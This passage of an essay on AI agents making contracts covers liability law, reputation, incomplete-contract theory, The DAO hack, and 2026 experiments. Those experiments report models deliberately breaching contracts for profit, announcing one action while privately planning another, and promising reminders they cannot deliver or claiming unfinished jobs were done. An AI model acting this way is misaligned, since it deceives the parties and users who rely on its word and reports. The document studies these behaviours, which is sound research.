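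In 2024 the United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national legislation. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution. An unexpected result is not enough to prevent attribution. The model law has no force until a state enacts it.

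In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent", the Act's term for automated software, helped to form it. This rule applies only if the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract is supposed to bind, and the Act leaves that question to other law.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, show why this may be hard to decide. Under the rules for human agents, a principal is liable for acts within the agent's actual authority, which is what the principal allowed, or its apparent authority, which is what the principal led others to believe it had allowed. Suppose the buyer told its agent to spend no more than 70 on the data feed, and the agent signed for 80. If the buyer's conduct gave the supplier good reason to think the agent could sign, the buyer owes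 80. But people increasingly give AI agents instructions as general as "go make $1 million", which leave it largely unclear what the agent may do. Few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control.

Those instructions are also a kind of incomplete contract. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that a designer can't specify everything an AI system should do, just as the parties to a contract can't specify every duty. Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and shared norms supply much of what is missing, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need similar support. A deal between two agents therefore has gaps at two levels, since the text may not cover an event and the principals may not have told either agent what to do about it.

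Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign legal responsibility for an agent's actions. Governments could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company, who would be liable for everything the agent does. This would give the other party someone to sue, but it would also make the registered person or company liable for actions they could not foresee. Alternatively, the law could treat agents as legal persons, as it does companies. An agent would then need assets in its own name that a court could seize.

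Xu prefers agents that have their own wallets and an identity independent of any human operator. Such an agent's promises are credible only up to the value of its assets, because an agent that holds 50 has little reason to fear a judgment for 500. A principal could also use such an agent to take risks at other people's expense. Rules on minimum capital or compulsory insurance could reduce the problem, but they would bring back the institutions that Xu hopes to avoid.

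Liability becomes harder to trace when agents hire other agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that liability follow the chain of contracts. If the buyer's agent hires a supplier, and the supplier hires a hosting service that fails, the buyer claims from the supplier and the supplier claims from the hosting service. The supplier bears the loss if the hosting service can't pay, so it has a reason to check whom it hires.

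In long chains they would add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. An agent's acceptance of liability is worth only as much as the assets behind it, so firebreaks also depend on a principal, an insurer or a deposit.

### How reputation supports an incomplete agreement

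Economists call agreements that rest on the value of future dealings relational contracts. Hadfield and Koh note that such contracts adapt well, since people can fill the gaps through shared norms. If a break-in forces the buyer to change its database, a supplier that insists on finishing the now useless feed has kept to the text but will probably lose the customer. The buyer can punish the supplier by taking its business elsewhere, without proving anything to a judge.

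The threat works only if the future gains at stake exceed the gain from breach. Reputation extends the threat to parties that meet only once, because others can refuse to deal with a party that has cheated.

In the data-feed deal, the buyer gains 30 from a hold-up, and each later deal is worth 20 to it. Suppose the buyer never meets the same supplier twice, and each new supplier has a chance *p* of learning about the hold-up and refusing to deal. If *d* is again the chance that another deal follows, the buyer expects to lose 20*pd*/(1 − *d*) from the hold-up. When *d* is 0.9, this loss is 180*p*, so the buyer does better to keep its word whenever *p* is above one in six, even if most suppliers never hear of the breach.

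A signed log can raise *p* by giving strangers evidence they can check. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest that marketplaces issue signed credentials. For example, a seller could show later buyers a certificate that it completed a transaction. Records that agents can falsify are much less useful. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, though it sometimes survives among players with shorter lives.

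Protection against tampering doesn't make a record complete or fair. A seller that keeps its own certificates can show its successes and leave out its failures, unless someone also publishes complaints. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent could build up a good record by accepting only easy tasks, and that a customer could report false failures to damage a competitor. When only the two parties can see what caused a delay, each may sign an accusation against the other, and outsiders can't tell which is true. Reputation among strangers therefore has the same problem as a court, because both depend on what outsiders can verify. Two parties who deal with each other directly avoid this problem because each can act on what it has seen.

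An agent's record may also be a poor guide to its next action, because the record belongs to a name or a key, and the principal can replace the model behind it overnight. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents should be able to trade their records. In such a market for reputation, a good record would have a price, so its owner would have a reason to protect it, but a buyer might acquire it in order to cheat.

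Reputation fails most easily when a party can abandon its name. Vatiero (2018), in *Smart contracts and transaction costs*, notes that a network can penalise only parties it can identify, while users of smart contracts often go by pseudonyms. An AI agent can get a new name more easily than a person or company can. Tomašev and colleagues describe an identifier that an agent derives from a new cryptographic key, without registering anywhere, and recommend it for disposable agents with temporary tasks. If the buyer can return under such a name on the same terms as before, it gains 30 from a hold-up without losing anything.

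Suppliers can respond by giving newcomers worse terms. Suppose they make every unknown buyer pay in advance, which rules out a hold-up, and charge it 90 instead of 80 for its first four deals. With *d* still at 0.9, a buyer that abandons its old name expects to lose about 31 in surcharges, slightly more than it gained from the hold-up. The threat deters hold-ups again, but every honest newcomer must pay the surcharge too.

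Linking names to people is another solution. Tomašev and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood", which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. One system relies on connections to people it has already verified, and another scans the iris. Proof of personhood also makes it harder for one operator to create a crowd of agents that vouch for each other. A company might still start again under a new corporate name, so a register of agents would have to identify the people who control the company.

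### How far the objection to institutions succeeds

Supporters of code reply, with good reason, that courts are slow and expensive and that their power mostly ends at a national border, while AI agents can make thousands of deals with foreign counterparties in less time than a lawyer needs to read one. Vatiero accepts that judges make mistakes and that smart contracts may be cheaper where courts work badly. Levy adds that wealthy parties who often appear in court tend to get better results there, and that many poorer people can't afford to go at all. A program that pays automatically may help those people more than a legal right they can't afford to enforce.

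The reply works for a single deal worth a fraction of a cent, such as one answer from a model, because the buyer can pay after receiving the answer or switch to another seller. It is less convincing for a long series of such deals. A seller that cheats on a million sales at a tenth of a cent each takes $1,000, and a marketplace with good records could add up the losses, suspend the seller and keep its deposit.

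A penalty can deter a breach even if it arrives months later, provided it is large and likely enough. But the assets may be gone by the time a court rules, because an agent can empty a wallet in seconds and its operator can delete the agent just as quickly. Code can help by freezing the money while the court decides who should have it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose institutions of this kind. In their design, AI overseers watch the market and flag suspected fraud or other anomalies. Automated adjudicators can then temporarily freeze an account or transaction while they collect evidence. Human experts handle only unusually complex, novel or important cases. All three levels rely on tamper-proof records of what the agents did. Tomašev and colleagues say this would make the legal question of liability manageable, but they don't claim it would settle the question.

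*Intelligent AI Delegation* builds similar support into the agreement itself. The contract would compensate an agent if the customer cancelled the task, and would allow renegotiation after unforeseen outside events. It could name a backup agent to take over the task and the payment if the first agent missed a deadline for proving its progress. The agent doing the work would also put up a deposit, which it could lose if a panel ruled against it. A program can enforce the backup clause on its own, but the renegotiation clause needs someone to decide whether an event was unforeseen and what the new terms should be.

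National borders are a more serious obstacle. If the buyer and the supplier are in different countries, the supplier may win its case at home and then have to ask a foreign court to collect the money. Merchants faced this difficulty before modern states regulated trade, and Hadfield and Koh note that private institutions helped solve it by keeping records of past behaviour and excluding cheats. Digital marketplaces could do the same across borders. But exclusion works only on members who want to stay, and a deposit covers losses only up to its own amount. If the buyer suffers a larger loss, such as from a leak of its customer data, it needs a court that can reach the supplier's other assets.

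These digital institutions are still proposals. Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that AI agents lacked the identity and registration systems that people and companies take for granted. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing small agent economies under supervision first, for example on a university's energy grid or a city's fleet of delivery vehicles.

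## Do AI agents keep agreements that nothing enforces?

If AI agents kept their word without being forced to, they would have little need for escrow, courts or deposits. The buyer's agent in the data-feed deal would pay the agreed 80 because it had promised to, and a signed record would be needed only to establish what the promise was. In 2026 several research groups tested whether agents built on language models do this. Most had agents make promises or perform contracts in games where the only consequence of a breach was the partner's reaction.

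### A contract with no court behind it

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents ContractSim, a simulation that is the closest test to a recorded agreement. One agent plays a customer and the other a caterer. In the negotiation stage, they have up to 50 rounds of messages to agree on prices, deliveries and a payment schedule.

The performance stage then runs for 11 weeks, with six payment weeks alternating with five production weeks. In each payment week, the customer decides how much to pay. The caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes, loses some of them to spoilage and short shipments, and decides what to deliver. Both sides can see the payments and deliveries, but only the caterer knows its costs and stock. After signing, they can't talk, renegotiate or appeal to an arbitrator. The contract sets no damages for a breach,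 so the injured side can only stop performing.

For comparison, Sajja and colleagues programmed three strategies. A complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract. An exploiter signs and then does nothing, so it never pays as a customer or delivers as a caterer. A conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it.

To study performance separately from bargaining skill, they supplied 180 ready-made contracts and ran 4,860 performance games. In two-thirds of the games, a language model (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol) played against one of the programmed strategies, and in the rest the strategies played each other. Each model was instructed to maximise its own utility, which meant profit for the caterer, and unspent money plus the value of the food for the customer. The table gives the share of games against a conditional complier in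 which each model broke the contract first, and the share of those breaches that looked deliberate.

| Model | Breached as customer | Deliberate | Breached as caterer | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until it had received all the food, then withheld the last payment. Gemini 3.6 Flash's failures as a caterer came mostly from bad planning, such as running out of ingredients or cash. A programmed conditional complier in the caterer's role broke the contract in only 2.8 per cent of games, so the models could have done much better. The difficulty of the contracts did not explain the breaches, since in the games with uncertain supplies the breach rate stayed about the same when a complier's chance of fulfilling the contract rose from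 55 to 95 per cent.

The figures for deliberate breach are less certain than the breach rates. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each agent's reasoning once and decided whether the agent had knowingly underperformed for profit. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 162 breaches as a customer, and Claude Opus 5.5 could not classify 63 of them because they came with no usable reasoning. Even if none of those 63 was deliberate, 58 per cent of the 162 would still be.

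Most of the models profited from breaking their agreements. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with cash and food worth $366 on average, compared with $344 for the conditional complier. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made about $54 and $55, compared with $49 for the conditional complier, but Gemini 3.6 Flash made only $41.

In one test contract, the customer owes the caterer 180 dollars, of which 130 is due before the second of five deliveries. The caterer then has 50 dollars left to collect and four deliveries to make. Ingredients for those four cost about 96 dollars at average prices, even if nothing spoils or goes missing, so a caterer that cares only about profit should stop delivering. Sajja and colleagues describe a Claude Opus 5 caterer that reasoned this way. It delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately broke the contract.

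The software that wrote these contracts looked for the largest expected benefit to both sides if both performed. It did not try to remove temptations to breach. Paying for each delivery as it arrived would probably have kept more caterers working, but the customer could still have refused to pay for the last one.

### What one added instruction changes

Sajja and colleagues then added text to the prompts. In one addition, they told the agent to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan so that it would never be forced to. In another, they told the agent that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. These additions lowered breach rates to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. An instruction to plan ahead and consider several possible outcomes had no significant effect, which again suggests that many of the breaches were deliberate.

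Obeying cost the agents money. When Sajja and colleagues combined the prohibition with the warning about future business, the customers' utility fell towards that of the programmed complier, and the caterers' profits fell well below the complier's. Compliance alone doesn't explain the caterers' lower profits, since the programmed complier kept its contracts and earned more.

The high breach rates therefore come from agents whose prompts asked for maximum utility and did not mention keeping promises. They do not show that the models are unable to keep a contract. A contract alone does not stop a profit-seeking agent from breaching it, but the agent's principal can change this behaviour by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. The principal may not want to, because it receives the profits from breach.

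The game also did not allow renegotiation. When prices jumped, a real caterer could ask for another week or a higher price, but the simulated one could only perform at a loss or break the contract. If it could have renegotiated, some of its breaches might have become amendments. GPT-5.6 Sol's unpaid final bills would still have been breaches, since a customer that already has all the food has nothing left to ask for. Sajja and colleagues found similar behaviour when they recast the game as a contract for hotel cleaning or for hosting AI models, so the catering story is not the cause.

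### Contracts that agents write for themselves

The models also negotiated contracts, reaching agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. The results were fairly efficient when prices and supplies were predictable, but worse under uncertainty. In the most difficult environment, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts from which both sides could expect to gain on average. A simple program that opened with an ambitious target and gradually lowered it did better. Across all environments, about 15 per cent of the agreements left at least one side worse off, in expectation, than if there had been no deal.

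None of the contracts contained a contingency clause. The parties could have let the caterer make up a shortfall the following week, or let the customer deduct it from the next payment. Such clauses can make a contract more valuable to both sides when supplies are uncertain. The effort of drafting doesn't explain their absence, because a model can write one in seconds. When the prompts suggested contingency clauses, the agents included them, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil.

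An agent can therefore breach an agreement without planning to. Sajja and colleagues estimated the chance that an agent would succeed if it tried to comply. That chance was at least 95 per cent for only 77 per cent of the negotiated contracts.

### Promises in public

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a series of single-round games. In the prompt, they told each model which action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rates ranged from 29 per cent for a small Qwen3 model to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

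This number is easy to misread because the models did not choose to make the promises they broke. The researchers wrote the announcements, and the prompts told the models to maximise their payout.

Many of the breaches did no harm. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, the whole group suffers unless at least one player volunteers. A player that announced it would volunteer can break its word without hurting anyone if another player volunteers, though nobody has released it from the promise. The models broke their word 73 per cent of the time when doing so would benefit them without harming the group, and 38 per cent of the time when it would benefit them at the group's expense.

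Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most explanations showed no awareness of breaking a promise. The prompts asked for only brief reasoning, so an agent may have weighed the promise without mentioning it. Still, an overseer that searched agents' explanations for an intention to deceive would miss most of these breaches.

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the agents choose their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same kinds of games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

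No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member, but broke 62 per cent of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10 and 98.6 per cent of its announcements, depending on the game. Where breaches were most frequent, more than 90 per cent of them followed a private plan to announce one action and take another. The models wrote these plans out, but the text may not reveal how they reached their decisions.

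The diner's dilemma, one of the games, shows that a breach rate can be a poor measure of harm. Five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 units of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each diner gains 3.8 by ordering it, whatever the others do. But if everyone orders it, each diner's enjoyment minus cost is 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

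GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke more than 96 per cent of their announcements in this game when each played with copies of itself. The GPT agents ordered expensive dishes and earned 2 each. The Llama agents announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, which earned them almost 3 each.

### When agents disagree about what a promise means

The same Llama model did badly in mixed groups. It tended to treat other agents' announcements as commitments, so when they announced cheap dishes, it ordered a cheap dish too. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 treated announcements as cheap talk, the game theory term for statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. They ordered expensive dishes whatever Llama announced.

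A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round on average, while each GPT agent earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, although the agents saw the results and rated one another's trustworthiness after every round. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements, presumably because it had more false statements to believe. Differences in pay were much smaller in the other games, where following someone's announcement doesn't directly earn them money.

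Signing a recorded agreement does not solve this problem. Two agents may agree on every word of the text while one regards it as binding and the other regards it as a statement of current intentions. The agent that regards it as binding will carry out its side first and lose. An agreement could state that its terms are binding, but the experiment did not test whether this would change behaviour.

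Experience made some agents more honest without making them more cooperative. When Claude and GPT agents shared a table, about 90 per cent of them began by announcing cheap dishes and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order expensive dishes. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they kept earning 2 each. An agent with a record of kept promises may therefore have stopped promising to cooperate.

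Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. The large differences between games support that warning and also make an agent's honesty in one kind of deal weak evidence of its honesty in another.

### What happens when software enforces the deal

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game that allows a direct comparison between promises and enforced contracts. Two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. An agent must give up a red chip to enter a red square and a blue chip to enter a blue one, but one agent starts with no blue chips and the other with no red ones. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

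The agents can promise to pay for each other's later moves, and can refuse to pay when the time comes. Without a contract, they failed to honour 32 per cent of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 1 per cent of the time and a small Qwen model 94 per cent. Some players failed because they had run out of chips, so these rates overstate deliberate breach.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In the programmatic version, a judge model turns the deal into a list of squares and which player will give a chip for each. Both agents must accept the list. Software then transfers a chip whenever a player moves to a listed square, and a player with no chip to give scores zero. The natural-language version has no list, so a judge model rereads the whole negotiation each turn and decides whether the deal covers the proposed move. If it does,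 the software transfers the chip in the same way. Both versions are therefore self-executing and differ mainly in how they record the terms.

On some boards, each player needs two chips from the other to reach the goal. Both players reached it 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 46 per cent with the natural-language contract and 79 per cent with the programmatic one.

The enforced natural-language contract did worse than no contract because agents seem to have relied on it even though it did not get them to the goal. Under both the natural-language and programmatic contracts, the agents agreed on about 1.3 squares per player, when each needed two, so they still had to make further deals during the game. They proposed three such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with the programmatic contract, but proposed only 1.4 and accepted 0.7 with the natural-language one. When agents turned down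 a deal, they cited the contract 94 per cent of the time under the natural-language version, compared with 74 per cent under the programmatic one. The programmatic contract's list of squares may make the missing ones easier to notice than a long conversation does.

On other boards, one player can reach the goal alone and the other depends on its help, which is closer to the data-feed deal. The programmatic contract raised the dependent player's average score by 68 per cent. Without enforcement, that player would have had to rely on a promise. The contract made no significant difference to the stronger player's average score, and Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models did not identify ways to use the stronger position to get better terms.

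These results come from older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the mismatches that hurt Llama at the dinner table could not occur. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board once under each kind of contract, and both sides needed help on only 20 boards, so the order of the three percentages is more informative than their exact size. The players could see the whole board from the start, so they never learned anything that made the list of squares out of date.

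*Efficacy of Commitment Devices (CDs) in Multi-Agent Games* describes an earlier experiment in which Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, offered binding contracts to agents built on Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Cooperation rose markedly in simple games, but results in complex ones were mixed. In a game about harvesting apples, GPT-4 agents sometimes incurred penalties for exceeding harvest limits they had agreed to, even though the penalties gave them a reason to comply.

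### Promises that an agent cannot carry out

An agent may also fail to keep an agreement because it was never able to. A chatbot that runs only when somebody writes to it will not act on "I will remind you tomorrow". Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. To test how often models make such promises, they sent them 293 requests for things like reminders, callbacks and notifications that a job had finished.

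Four small open-weight models with no tools and no information about when they would run gave a faulty answer 45.9 per cent of the time. Most of these answers contained an empty promise, and others claimed that the job was already done. The automatic checker also flagged some harmless answers, and after allowing for these, Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5 per cent or more. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a faulty answer only 4.4 per cent of the time, and usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted. Its rate may be too low, because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the answers, including its own.

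Telling the small models how they ran reduced faulty answers to 25 per cent when no tool was available. It made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, since some models promised a reminder and then never used the tool to set one. Stricter instructions to use the right tool or admit that they couldn't help worked better, but also made the models refuse more requests that they could have met. Checking every answer and rewriting the faulty ones removed slightly more failures and caused fewer needless refusals.

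These agents made their promises to users, not to other agents, but a contract between agents could have the same fault. The supplier's agent might promise to warn the buyer within a minute if the data feed fails, even though nothing will wake the agent when that happens. The threat of a penalty can't make the agent send the warning, but it may persuade the supplier to install a monitor.

This fault depends only on the agent's tools and software, so it can be detected before anyone signs, unlike a planned breach. The buyer's agent could ask for proof that a monitoring job exists and refuse to sign without it.

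### Would a rational agent keep its word anyway?

Even without a court or any prospect of repeat business, a purely self-interested agent might still have a reason to keep a contract. If others can tell that it breaks contracts, they won't sign one with it. Sajja and colleagues use this idea to defend keeping agreements as a standard of rational behaviour. They draw on the theory of resolute choice, in which an agent evaluates whole plans before it acts, adopts the best one and carries it out, even if changing course later would benefit it more.

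In the data-feed deal, a buyer that decides only when payment is due will force the price down from 80 to 50, so the supplier refuses to sign. A resolute buyer chooses its plan before the supplier decides. If the supplier can see that the buyer plans to pay 80, the supplier signs and the buyer gains 20. If the visible plan were to pay 50, the buyer would gain nothing. The buyer therefore does better by planning to pay 80 and sticking to that plan.

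Sajja and colleagues prove that a resolute agent will comply with a contract if both sides gain when both perform it, a breach would leave the victim worse off than no deal, and the potential victim knows the other side's plan before signing. They also prove that, if either side might cheat, a resolute agent should plan to perform as long as its partner does and to stop if the partner doesn't. This second proof assumes that stopping would hurt a cheating partner enough to make cheating unprofitable.

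The condition about the victim leaves a large gap. If the buyer plans to pay 65, the supplier still comes out 5 ahead after spending 60, so it signs even knowing the plan. The buyer then gains 35 instead of 20. The argument protects the supplier against a loss but doesn't ensure that it receives the contract price. Threatening to stop performing doesn't help, since the supplier has already delivered. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover breaches that are both small and late, and suggest that institutions may be needed to deter them.

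As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol usually broke contracts by failing to make a payment. It gained an average of about $22 per game from breaking contracts, while a caterer earned $49 when both sides complied. So most caterers probably still made a profit and would have signed even if they had foreseen the missing payment.

Under the test contract described above, a caterer that stopped after the second payment would have collected 130 dollars for one delivery worth 70 dollars to the customer. No customer who expected this would sign, so a resolute caterer would not plan it. The Claude Opus 5 caterer that abandoned its contract when the remaining payments fell short of its costs was not acting resolutely.

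However, the performance games gave the agents no reason to be resolute. The agents received contracts already in force, and their programmed partners could not reject an untrustworthy agent, so keeping a contract could cost an agent money but could not win it business. A fairer test would let agents inspect one another, or one another's records, and choose whom to deal with.

The hardest condition to meet is that the other side knows the plan. Sajja and colleagues suggest that an agent could infer it from its partner's past conduct or by simulating the partner. When many principals use the same few models, a supplier could run the buyer's model on the contract before signing to see whether it pays. But this test may mislead without the buyer's prompt, which the supplier doesn't normally see. In ContractSim, a short addition to the prompt was enough to change how often the models kept their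 contracts. The buyer could also show the supplier one prompt and run another, or change the prompt once the feed is ready.

To make the promise believable, the buyer would have to lock its agent's instructions until payment and prove to the supplier that it had done so. Remote attestation might provide that proof. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, it lets the two sides check the Airlock's code. The supplier would then rely on a technical restraint as well as the agent's word.

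## What happens when something unforeseen occurs?

Locking an agent's instructions can make it keep an agreement as written, but it doesn't help when something happens that the agreement doesn't cover. Holden and Malani cite a 1941 case in which a contractor who had agreed to excavate a cellar unexpectedly struck rock. The customer promised a higher price, and the court upheld the promise. A smart contract with no provision for changes would have paid only the original price, and a contractor losing money every day might have walked away.

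Economists disagree about how much such gaps matter in theory. Smart contracts have run long enough to show what happens in practice.

### Contracts about payoffs instead of events

Tirole's objection to the standard models is that parties with good foresight can often manage without describing future events. It comes from a theorem he proved with Eric Maskin in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), which starts from the fact that parties ultimately care about payoffs. The buyer of the data feed may be unable to say which database it will use next year, but it can still say how much a working feed might be worth to it and how likely each value is. The parties can write the contract in terms of those values and probabilities and fill in the technical details later.

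No court can look up what the feed is worth to the buyer, so the contract has to rely on the parties' reports. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives a procedure that gets the parties to report honestly. Suppose the price rises with the buyer's reported value, which rewards the supplier for tailoring the feed carefully. The feed is worth 100 to the buyer, but the buyer reports 70 to get a lower price. The supplier can challenge the report, and the buyer must then pay the supplier a fine of 50. Next, the supplier offers the feed at 85. A buyer that valued the feed at 70 would refuse, but this buyer gains 15 by accepting, which proves that its report was false. If the buyer refuses the offer, the challenge fails and the supplier pays a fine of 100.

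The supplier must make an offer that an honest buyer would refuse. If the buyer had truthfully reported 100, the supplier would have had to ask for more than 100. The buyer would have refused, and the supplier would have lost 50 on the two fines. The supplier therefore challenges only false reports, and a buyer that expects this tells the truth. Neither side has to describe a database in advance.

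This result, known as the irrelevance theorem, depends on several assumptions. The parties must agree on the probabilities of their possible payoffs, and both must be able to observe afterwards what happened. They must also be able to commit not to renegotiate. Finally, the best contract must be "welfare-neutral". This means that if two situations differ only in ways that don't affect what either party wants, the contract gives the parties the same payoffs in both. A profit bonus for an employee can violate this condition. Once the profit is earned, its size may not affect what either side wants next, but the employer still wants the bonus to depend on it because profit is a sign of effort.

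Maskin adds that the theorem shows only that parties who can't describe future events do as well as parties who can. Either group's contract may still fall short of the ideal, because the parties may be unable to prove important facts to a court.

Ilya Segal and, separately, Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied with models in which gaps do matter. According to Maskin, both replies depend on the parties being unable to rule out renegotiation. The supplier must pay the fine of 100 to an outsider, because a buyer who stood to collect it would refuse even a good offer. But if the parties can renegotiate, then just before the supplier pays, both would be better off cancelling the fine and splitting the 100 between themselves. The buyer would then get 50 by refusing the offer and only 15 by accepting it. It would therefore refuse, the justified challenge would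 fail, and the buyer could lie without being caught.

These models also assume complexity, meaning that the parties will want to trade one good out of a great many and can't tell in advance which one. In the data-feed deal, the possible goods are all the specifications that the buyer's next database might require. When there are enough possibilities and the parties can always renegotiate, a contract does no better than no contract.

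Maskin proposes replacing the fine with a gamble. If a challenge fails, the supplier has an even chance of paying the buyer a large sum or receiving the same sum from it. The buyer gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. If the supplier dislikes risk, a large enough sum deters it from making false challenges. Maskin suggests that a computer could draw the result the moment the buyer refuses the offer, which would leave no time to renegotiate.

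This solution works poorly for AI agents. An agent that maximises expected profit is indifferent to a fair gamble of any size, so the gamble doesn't deter it. Its principal may dislike risk, but is very unlikely to stake thousands on a deal that is worth 40 to the two sides together. Software may help more by blocking renegotiation. Holden and Malani hope to use smart contracts to enforce truth-telling procedures of this kind.

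Maskin and Tirole wanted to show what fully rational parties could achieve in principle. They didn't expect anyone to use their procedures, and Maskin conceded that real parties may be unable to forecast their payoffs.

### Why cheap drafting still leaves gaps

*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) considers whether AI could make drafting so much cheaper that contracts would cover nearly every contingency. But the agents in ContractSim wrote contingency clauses only when the prompt suggested them.

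There is also a theoretical reason to expect gaps. In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) ask how finely a contract should distinguish between levels of performance. In their model, one party hires another and can punish a breach only if it proves that the other side did something different from what it promised. Before signing, the hiring party must define terms and decide what will count as evidence. It pays a "front-end" cost for every pair of actions it wants to be able to tell apart. It may also pay "back-end" costs when it gathers evidence of what happened.

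Suppose the data-feed contract sets several standards for delay, between zero and one second, and the parties consider adding another in the middle of a gap of length *t*. Corrao and colleagues show that when the gap is small, the benefit of the new standard shrinks with the cube of *t*, because the existing standards are already close to what the parties want. The cost shrinks more slowly, with the square of *t*, because the contract must now distinguish every delay just above the new standard from every delay just below it, and the number of such pairs scales with *t*².

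If the benefit is *t*³ and the cost is *ct*², a new standard is worth adding only when *t* is greater than *c*. With *c* at 0.1, the parties stop adding standards once the gaps are down to a tenth of a second. If the cost of drafting falls by a factor of a thousand, they stop at a tenth of a millisecond.

Corrao and colleagues prove that any front-end cost, however small, makes it best for a contract to specify only a finite number of performance levels. Back-end costs alone don't have this effect, even when large. The upper limit on the number of levels doesn't rise merely because each unit of performance is worth more, which may explain why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases like "best efforts".

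The theorem is a weaker obstacle to AI agents than it may seem. A contract with ten thousand levels of delay is still incomplete by the paper's definition, but few buyers would notice the difference between it and a complete one. The model also places every action on a single scale that the parties understand in advance, so we can learn little from it about events that nobody thought of.

The model is more useful for showing that drafting is only part of the front-end cost. An agent can write "delay shall not exceed 40 milliseconds" for almost nothing, but the parties still have to agree where to measure the delay, and someone has to install a monitor and test the code that reads its measurements. Corrao and colleagues point out that a party usually can't prove a breach just by showing that it lost money, so a contract written in terms of payoffs would need evidence too. Rinehart doubts that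 data logs or a model's explanations would meet legal standards of proof. He also expects US rules against practising law without a licence to slow down AI drafting.

Rinehart also mentions computational limits. Thirty events that may or may not happen can combine in more than a billion ways. An agent can cover many of these combinations with a general rule, but the rule may give an absurd result in one that nobody checked.

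### Four failures on public blockchains

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws* reports that the fund sold about 1.15 billion tokens in the spring of 2016. Investors paid about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, which was then worth about $150 million. They could vote on what to fund, and an investor who disagreed could move a share of the money into a separate fund. But the code paid out the share before it reduced the investor's recorded balance. On 17 June, an attacker's program requested the same payment repeatedly before the balance changed, and took 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the total.

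Money in a newly separated fund had to stay there for about four weeks, so Ethereum's users had time to decide what to do. Some wanted a "hard fork", a change to the network's rules that would move the money back. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation that there was no right decision and that no single organisation could make the choice.

Most of the network adopted the fork on 20 July. The fork moved about 12 million ether into a contract that paid the investors back. This included the ether the attacker had taken and the rest of the fund, which friendly hackers had already removed to protect it. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 per cent of miners, who add new entries to the ledger, were working on the new version. Six days later, he announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the foundation would support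 the new version, citing a vote of ether holders and the choices of application developers.

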